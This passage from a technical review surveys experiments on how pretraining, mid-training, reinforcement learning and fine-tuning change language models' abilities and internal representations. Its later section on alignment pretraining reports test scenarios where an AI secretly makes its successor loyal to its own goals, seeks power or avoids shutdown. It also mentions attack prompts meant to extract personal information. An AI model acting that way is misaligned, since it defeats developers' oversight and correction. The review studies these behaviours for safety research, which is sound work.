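The same grammar shows how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight, ρ, that made a contraction more likely whenever one was possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all equally likely to begin with, the program picks the contraction 25% of the time with ρ = 1 and 57% of the time with ρ = 4. During reinforcement learning, models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably learned to combine steps, while those pretrained with a higher ρ learned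 to do so earlier and more often.

A higher ρ produces more consecutive contractions as well as more contractions overall. To separate the two effects, a control experiment used pretraining data with about as many contractions as the data for ρ = 2, but fewer in a row. The resulting model did about as badly as the one with ρ = 1, so the model needed to have seen contractions follow one another, not just single steps. Reinforcement learning built its procedures from what the model had learned in pretraining, but the pretrained model did not already contain them in finished form.

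### The same test on a 4-billion-weight model

The small model could have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites, because the letters in the grammar are fixed. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on circuits of logic gates with Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times larger. An "xor" gate is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so B xor B is always false, and A xor (B xor B) equals A. A step-by-step solution removes one gate per line, while a macro removes several at once.

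The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens, then used SFT to teach the model what each gate does and how to remove one at a time. None of the SFT examples contained the macros they later analysed. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding the final answer and setting a limit of 128 tokens. After SFT alone, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the limit, but rarely solved those with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits that required saving one, two, three and four lines respectively. A program confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid, so the successes did not depend on the kind of invalid step that the grammar's reward allowed.

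Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not rely on memorised strings. The table shows how often it correctly used four macros on new circuits where they applied.

| Macro | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
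| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three macros, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model seems to have learned a general way to remove such parts. The last macro works differently, and the model never used it.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data very likely included Boolean algebra, so the model could have recognised the gates once SFT had taught it what they do. SFT had also trained it to remove one gate per line, which may have suppressed an ability to skip steps, much as Llama's single-function training may have done. The last row of the table, a standard law of logic called absorption, is some evidence against this. The model never used absorption, and it probably would have at least once if reinforcement learning had only brought out what it knew from textbooks.

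### Learning to correct errors

Some skills are harder to add late. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li, with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu, pretrained models on artificial school math problems with error-free solutions. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of bags in different classrooms, and all arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep it easy. The models' most common mistake was starting to calculate a quantity before working out the ones it depended on.

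Just after a model had named a quantity it could not calculate yet, a probe of its internal vectors detected the mistake about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning a small number of weights was enough for the model to detect errors with over 99% accuracy. The fine-tuning therefore mostly brought out something the model had already learned from correct solutions.

Training models to correct their mistakes was harder. The researchers inserted wrong steps into solutions, each followed immediately by its correction. Models pretrained on this text were more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text. Even when about half the steps had an inserted error, the models still wrote mostly correct steps and used corrections only when they made a mistake. But when the researchers pretrained a model on error-free solutions and then fine-tuned it on the corrections with LoRA, which makes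 only limited changes to the weights, its accuracy did not improve significantly.

Full fine-tuning did teach the models to correct themselves, given enough examples of corrections, although the researchers compare this to continued pretraining. A short or light adjustment was not enough. Allen-Zhu states the result more strongly in a 2026 paper, writing that full fine-tuning fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. The experiment used only supervised training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could have taught the same skill.

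### Two-hop questions

In Part 4.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu tested another basic skill in models pretrained on ordinary web text. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, some transformers and others using three alternative designs, on one or two trillion tokens each. He then gave them a short text that listed three people's birth years and named three other people, each described as born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people. This is a two-hop question because the model must find the person with the same birth year and then look up that year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

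Almost every kind of model scored within 5 points of guessing on questions that required following a link and then looking up a year. The exceptions were the transformers with 8 billion weights, which got about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. All the models could answer a one-hop question, with the year stated directly, at least 99% of the time when there was no other text in between.

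These measurements are of base models. The models also seem to have had to give the year immediately, and they might have done better if they had first written down who shared a birth year with whom. Allen-Zhu advises developers to include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, well before the first trillion tokens, rather than save them for mid-training or post-training. He supports this with the results on error correction and with earlier work on using stored facts. The inference is reasonable, but he did not test it by adding two-hop examples early to some models and late to others. Two-hop questions might be easy to teach late, since Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that practice at combining two steps can help a lot.

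### Mid-training as preparation

If reinforcement learning requires certain skills, mid-training is an obvious time to supply them. Qu, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together in a controlled setting. They found that reinforcement learning helped most with tasks near the edge of what the model could already do, and that moving part of a fixed compute budget into mid-training could make the later gains generalise substantially better. They also cite work by Gandhi and colleagues in which continued pretraining on text rich in habits such as checking and backtracking allowed a model that had stalled under reinforcement learning to keep improving.

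On this view, the highest-scoring model is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Qu cites a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after SFT sometimes performed worse after the same reinforcement learning.

Qu proposes to measure a model's readiness in two ways. Full-solution support, a relative of Li and Liu's accessible support, is how often complete correct solutions appear within a realistic number of samples. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each step when someone gives it the intermediate result and tells it which operation to apply. Because one unreliable step can spoil a solution, Qu takes the lowest success rate:

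coverage(x) = min_j q_j(x),

where q_j(x) is the probability of carrying out step j of problem x correctly. These two measures give three regimes:

| Regime | Single steps | Complete solutions | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | Reliable | Appear in samples | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Examples of combined steps, a curriculum, or rewards for intermediate steps |
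| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Rare or absent | Mid-training, SFT or distillation on the missing steps |

A model could also appear to solve whole problems while failing at the individual steps. Qu treats this as a warning that the list of steps is wrong or that the model is using memorised answers or a shortcut.

To test the scheme, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the result. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned either F alone or both operations by SFT, and some then saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All of them then had the same 150 updates of GRPO on problems with two to four operations. These are the percentages correct with one attempt, before and after GRPO:

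| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

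In the third row, all three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. GRPO did not improve the two Qwen models at all. After only 100 combined examples, the same GRPO training brought large gains.

Gemma improved even without combined examples. Its training records show that before GRPO, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were enough to get reinforcement learning started. If it solved each of the 6 only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would have produced no success about 63% of the time, so the test was too small to detect what Gemma could do.

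The experiment gives stronger evidence for the importance of full-solution support than for that of primitive coverage. After learning F and seeing 300 combined examples, the models still scored near zero when asked to apply G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A test of single steps can therefore miss a skill that the model has. Qu acknowledges that no result yet shows primitive coverage predicting anything that full-solution support doesn't.

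### From artificial tasks to ordinary ones

If reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer can produce valid procedures that a model almost never found in 1,024 attempts, then such training can do more than reweight complete solutions within the model's practical reach. One clear case would be enough to show this, and the grammar and circuit experiments both come close to providing one. They don't measure how much of the improvement in a commercial model has the same origin.

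Artificial tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well in some ways, because the researchers teach every step just before the test, each problem divides into known steps, and a program can grade the result exactly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning has less clearly defined skills and more varied ways of combining them. A proof may have several valid routes with different steps, and a model may know some of those steps well and others barely. Ordinary mathematics problems may also resemble ones the model has already seen whole, in which case more of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from strengthening what the model can already do.

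Failures in small models are weaker evidence about large ones. In Allen-Zhu's tests, transformers with 8 billion weights began to answer two-hop questions that smaller ones could only guess at. A larger model may also sample the first successful combinations without any special examples.

Qu suggests a test that could help apply these ideas to ordinary problems. A researcher gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. By varying the number of steps, the researcher can see how much help the model needs. If a model almost never solves a problem alone but usually finishes when given the first two steps, it probably has trouble getting started, and further training on the later steps would help little.

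## Measurements of what changes inside the network

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what training did to its network, so researchers also compare the network before and after post-training. Some compare the weights. Others compare activations, the internal vectors the network computes as it reads a text, or look for circuits, small groups of components that carry out a task together. If post-training only brings out existing abilities, the old circuits should survive and the changes should be small. But small changes don't prove that post-training added nothing, because a small change could also add something new.

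### Old circuits after fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew, because they had either compiled a program into the weights or pretrained the model on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they took a pretrained model that could count the a's in a string but had hardly practised counting b's, and fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

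The model learned to rely on a pattern in the strings and failed on strings without it. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations. They call such a thin, removable addition a wrapper.

This result depends on the set-up. The model already had an ability that nearly gave the right answer, and the wrapper was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. In the compiled models, ten times that rate changed which letters the model attended to, provided the data offered no shortcut. Models with more practice on b in pretraining were still not good at counting it, but they learned to count it properly during fine-tuning.

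Jain and colleagues also took models that wrote simple stories and fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. They then retrained the models to write twists and compared them with a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Before retraining, two of the six fine-tuned models and the control all used twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models used them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. The ability had apparently survived fine-tuning, which is a problem for developers who hope to delete dangerous abilities this way. But nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the gap between 44% and 31% would then be only two stories.

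Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama-7B. The model read what was in each of seven boxes and had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". It chose the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than on this task, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time.

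To find the circuit, the researchers studied attention heads, the units that copy information between positions in a text. They replaced signals from individual heads with signals from a scrambled version of the problem. If this made the right answer much less likely, they added the head to the circuit. The final circuit had 72 heads in four groups, which together locate the right object in the text, pass its position to the end of the sentence, and fetch the object from there. Finally, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages to see how well the circuit worked alone.

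| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | 72-head circuit alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit was still present after fine-tuning and worked better, but it explains less than half of the 16-point improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 attention heads, which included roughly the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

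They also copied activations from the tuned models into Llama-7B while both read the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. This shows that the models represent objects in compatible ways. It doesn't show where the improvement arose, because those outputs already contain the tuned model's answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the position also improved accuracy considerably, which is better evidence that fine-tuning had improved an earlier step.

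### Steering base models to reason

Researchers can push a model towards some behaviour by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to its activations as it generates text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used such vectors to make R1-distilled models backtrack (drop one line of reasoning and try another) more often.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the signal behind backtracking already exists in the base model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B reasoning texts written by its distilled version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and computed

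v = average activation just before backtracking − average activation overall.

The best positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. Adding v to the distilled model made it backtrack about as readily as adding a vector computed from its own activations. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions (their cosine similarity was 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction). But neither vector made the base model backtrack, so fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing signal to a behaviour it did not trigger before. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. They also found that the signal and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other, so the signal can be only part of the mechanism.

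A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), got base models to reason. It compared nine reasoning models with the base models they were made from. (The figures here are from the 2026 version.) Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four were distilled from R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

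The researchers first identified the kinds of reasoning step that each model used. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence of its solutions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each vector from a few components, and here it had only 5 to 15 to choose from. Another language model read the sentences that activated each component most and described the role of those sentences in the reasoning.

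Next, the researchers trained one steering vector per component. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and found the positions where the two models would have chosen different tokens. They adjusted the vectors so that adding the right one at one of these positions made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small network set the strength of the added vector.

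In the final test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The measure of success was

recovery = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is an accuracy. These are some of the results on MATH500:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Recovery |
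| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Recovery averaged 76% across three mathematics benchmarks for the models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their table gives about 8% for the four distilled pairs and reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new steps. The three 32B pairs are the best evidence for this difference because they start from the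 same base model and have similar gaps to close. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

Part of the gap that steering closed probably has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems without steering, slightly below the 7B model, and 95.5% with the ORZ vectors. The prompt or the form of its answers presumably held back a model of that size. On the harder MATH500 problems, steering left about half of the gap for the two larger ORZ models.

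The steering also brings in information from the trained model. The vectors come from its solutions, and it has to run alongside the base model to determine when to apply them. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too sparse to pass on answers, since it affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the ORZ pairs. A simple count shows that this sparsity doesn't rule it out. If a 500-token solution has 30 steered tokens and 15 vectors to choose from, the choice of positions and vectors could carry up to about 280 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10. The vectors more plausibly do what their labels suggest, because choosing them at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Still, the experiment shows only that base models can carry out many of the steps when steered, not that they know when to take them. Qu's small models had a similar problem when they could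 do each step reliably but never produced a complete solution.

### Comparing features across models

A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If s_T and s_O are the sizes of these vectors for the tuned and original models, the ratio

s_T / (s_O + s_T)

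is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for a feature found only in the tuned model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied this method to two Qwen base models and to versions that they trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning on the same dataset. Most features had ratios near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. (The two methods did not get the same information from the dataset, because SFT learns from a teacher's full solutions.)

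Researchers looked at problems that a base model got wrong and the same model got right after reinforcement learning. For each kind of task, they identified the features that were more active in the trained model, then kept only those that were more active across every kind of task. Switching these features off made the trained model significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its scores. This supports the view that reinforcement learning strengthens features the base model already has.

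It is less clear that these features are about reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five answer options, so the base model had done no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% and ended at 76.1%. Qwen3-4B-Base probably wasn't answering in the form the test required, since the training is unlikely to have taught common sense to one model and not the other.

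*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a feature exclusive to a Qwen2.5-3B model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and this feature alone was enough to steer the model's tool use. Its exclusivity may not show that training added something new, because some crosscoders reserve part of the feature list for each model, which makes those features exclusive by design. Even if the feature is new, the model may have learned a format for calling tools rather than how to solve a new kind of problem.

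### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each training stage. Weights that differed by no more than 0.00001 counted as unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning from a base model.

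The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models scored at least as well as the models from the first training, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights were the same as in those models. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

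Much of this pattern comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical step moves it by about 0.000001, so it would need about 80 steps in the same direction. The training signal reaches nearly all the weights, but most of the adjustments are too small to change the stored values. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates the sparsity. Rounding may also explain some of the overlap between runs, because the same weights would be easy to move past the threshold each time.

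Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than SFT when researchers account for the number format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted using a threshold that depends on each weight's size, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell as reinforcement learning continued, while accuracy went up and down, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

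Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to where the training responses come from. They found much the same sparsity with and without a KL penalty, but large differences between training on responses close to the model's own and training on responses from elsewhere:

| Method and model | Responses close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on its own correct samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
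| SFT on other responses, Llama-3.1-8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO without that preparation, Zephyr-7B | No | about 7% |

This fits Li and Liu's argument that the source of the responses matters more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. However, several of these models came from different developers, who may have used different learning rates, and according to the rounding analysis, the learning rate is the main cause of sparsity.

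### Low-rank updates

Researchers also measure the rank of an update, which is the number of independent directions it contains. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix is a sum

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's and v's are vectors and the σ's give the strength of each term, in descending order. The rank is the number of terms with a strength above zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), on the other hand, reports that these updates are approximately low-rank, unlike those from SFT and distillation, and that the first term alone accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) likewise kept most of the performance on MATH with rank-1 versions of the updates. The updates also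 grew along a nearly straight line, so early training was enough to predict later versions of the model that performed as well as fully trained ones.

Both descriptions can be correct. Suppose the first term has strength 10 and a thousand others have strength 1. The rank is 1,001, but one direction is ten times as strong as any other. That direction accounts for only 9% of the update's squared size (100 out of 1,100). *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real updates, too, the many weak terms account for almost all of the squared size. The first term works alone only if it is scaled up to the size of the full update, by a factor of about 3.3 in this example. The rank-1 models therefore contain a larger change in that one direction than training produced.

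Ye and colleagues found that dropping the weak terms of the update hurt performance outside mathematics. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO, a model trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on instruction-following and from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety benchmark. They conclude that the weak terms preserve the model's other abilities, but scaling the remaining term could also have caused the drop. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3% on the safety benchmark with no update, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 77.4%, and the rank-1 version of that model scored 73.2%. If the instruct model was the starting point, as it appears to have been, it was already safe without the weak terms before the scaled term was added.

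### What a small change can contain

A change that is small relative to the model can still have plenty of room for a new procedure or a long list of facts. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million weights. A rank-1 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes only 8,192 numbers, but a model of that size has a couple of hundred large matrices, so changing all of them takes around two million numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring adapters in bits, not as a share of the model's weights.

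A tiny change can also produce behaviour that the system never showed before. Changing one character may be enough to make a program that sorts numbers in ascending order sort them in descending order, which the original program would never do, however many times it ran. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's backtracking may be a similar case. The base model already contained the signal but did not backtrack even when Ward and colleagues amplified it. If the budget covers only this kind of steering, fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack by using an existing signal in a new way. A larger budget of prompts or samples might have shown that the base model could already backtrack.

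Studies of sparsity and rank also lack an important control, because they mostly examine models whose abilities before training are uncertain. Researchers could make the same measurements on Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model, which learned to solve problems it had failed in 1,024 attempts. If its updates were just as sparse or low-rank, those properties could not count as evidence that a model had learned nothing new.

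A large change to a model's weights does not show that the model has learned something new. SFT on another model's answers can alter most of the weights while mainly changing the style of the responses. Which weights change may matter more than how many. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, their model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

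## Experiments that put alignment into pretraining instead

Developers also use post-training to change a model's dispositions, so that it refuses some requests, avoids insulting people and doesn't reveal private information. A base model already has some tendencies of this kind from its pretraining text. To find out how much these tendencies matter, several groups changed that text, or the way the model learned from it, and compared the results with models aligned only after pretraining.

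### Human preferences from the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretrained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid using offensive language or revealing personal information and, for code, to follow Python's style guide. Despite the title, a program, not a person, scored every sentence or line of the text for each of the three aims.

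The best of the five methods was conditional training, which puts one marker before each acceptable sentence and another before each unacceptable one. The model learns from all the text, but also learns which marker goes with which kind. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the marker for acceptable sentences. The output's average toxicity score, measured with the same program used to score the training data, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding the offensive documents also worked, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method.

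They then compared conditional training throughout pretraining with ordinary pretraining followed by conditional training on the last part of the data. All the models were trained on the same amount of text. The program found 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters of output when the markers were present throughout, 1.8 when they were only in the second half, and 2.3 when they were only in the last tenth. The model with markers throughout was also more resistant to prompts that InstructGPT wrote to make it reveal personal information. It took ten rounds of these attacks to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

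This experiment does not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more feedback, because the model that started first was also trained on the most markers. A model with markers only in the first half of training would have helped separate these effects. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. Developers usually fine-tune on far less than a tenth of the training data, so the usual practice would probably have done even worse. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but dropped it because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning in their experiments.

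### Filtering and adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model later behaves as an assistant. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and may then do so itself when developers turn it into an assistant.

The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained one on the ordinary text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems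 faced a difficult choice and behaved badly for one model's set or well for the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers the model being tested two actions. In one question, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question, with the options in both orders. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote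 no documents for the other 1,503.

These are the misalignment rates before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. They were tested with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the questions with matching documents, the model with added positive text chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The difference in training text therefore still had a large effect after identical post-training.

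After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was *less* misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that the model has already learned to represent. But they trained only one model of each kind, using about 20,000 GPU hours each, so the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

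A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the ordinary base model's rate of 45% may mean that it had little preference either way. It could also have had firm preferences that favored the good and bad actions about equally often, since the average doesn't distinguish between these cases. The extra negative text moved the rate to 51%, still close to chance. The rate of 9% is far from chance and shows that the model had learned to prefer the good option.

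It is harder to determine what the model had learned. It improved even on the questions without matching documents, so it did not just memorise answers to particular situations. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing the option that sounds responsible would earn a good score on either. A model can also recognise the right choice between two sentences and still act differently over a long task with tools and no list of options. The researchers acknowledge that their 6.9-billion-weight models were too weak for such tests. The results also do not show whether a much larger model would keep the same tendency.

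The comparison also put post-training at a disadvantage. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, whereas the test covered deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Only the added pretraining documents addressed those subjects directly. A fair comparison would need equally relevant examples in SFT or DPO. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which many developers now use heavily. So the 25-point gap shows that ordinary post-training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining, but not that post-training cannot do so.

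### How late the text can come

The positive documents also worked when they were added late. In another comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* reports a misalignment rate after post-training of 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and mid-training, and 15.2% when they came only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of base-model training. (These rates are higher than 9%, apparently because they were measured without the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.) The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, late documents had an even larger effect than early ones. Developers can therefore add such text to a finished base model without pretraining it again. The results also mean that the benefit depends more on what the documents contain than on how early they appear in training.

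The models became slightly less capable. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Including them throughout led to the largest drops, 11 points each, on tests of easy science questions and everyday physical knowledge. With only one run per model, some of this could be chance.

Other results on timing are mixed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data sources the same and started measures such as rephrasing harmful content after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the models were often most robust when the measures started at 20% or 60%, especially after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the researchers also steered the model towards safer text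 during generation. The early start also made safe and harmful examples easier to tell apart in the model's activations. Starting early may therefore teach a clearer distinction between the two without always producing the safest default behaviour.

The text a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also affect how it generalises from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that sets out how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. This is plausible because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. For instance, if the examples show an assistant declining to give out a customer's address, the assistant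 might be protecting people's privacy or following company orders. A model may generalise the first way if its earlier documents were about privacy, and the second way if they were about obedience.

One possible explanation is the persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them as the assistant. The theory resembles Zhou and colleagues' claim that alignment selects among the formats in the pretraining text, but it is about characters. If the theory is right, adding documents to pretraining could change which characters are available and how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

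The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues on its blog that post-training influences a model's overall alignment much more than pretraining does. The experiments above do not refute this for the largest models, whose post-training is longer and more varied than any in these studies. But they do show that a developer who uses modest post-training cannot assume the base model is neutral.

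### Abilities that a model does not show

Conditional training illustrates the difference between a model's tendencies and its abilities. Korbak and colleagues' model learned from offensive sentences as well as acceptable ones, so the marker for unacceptable text would presumably still make it produce offensive ones. Similarly, training only Llama 2's output layer was enough to reproduce the chat model's refusals.

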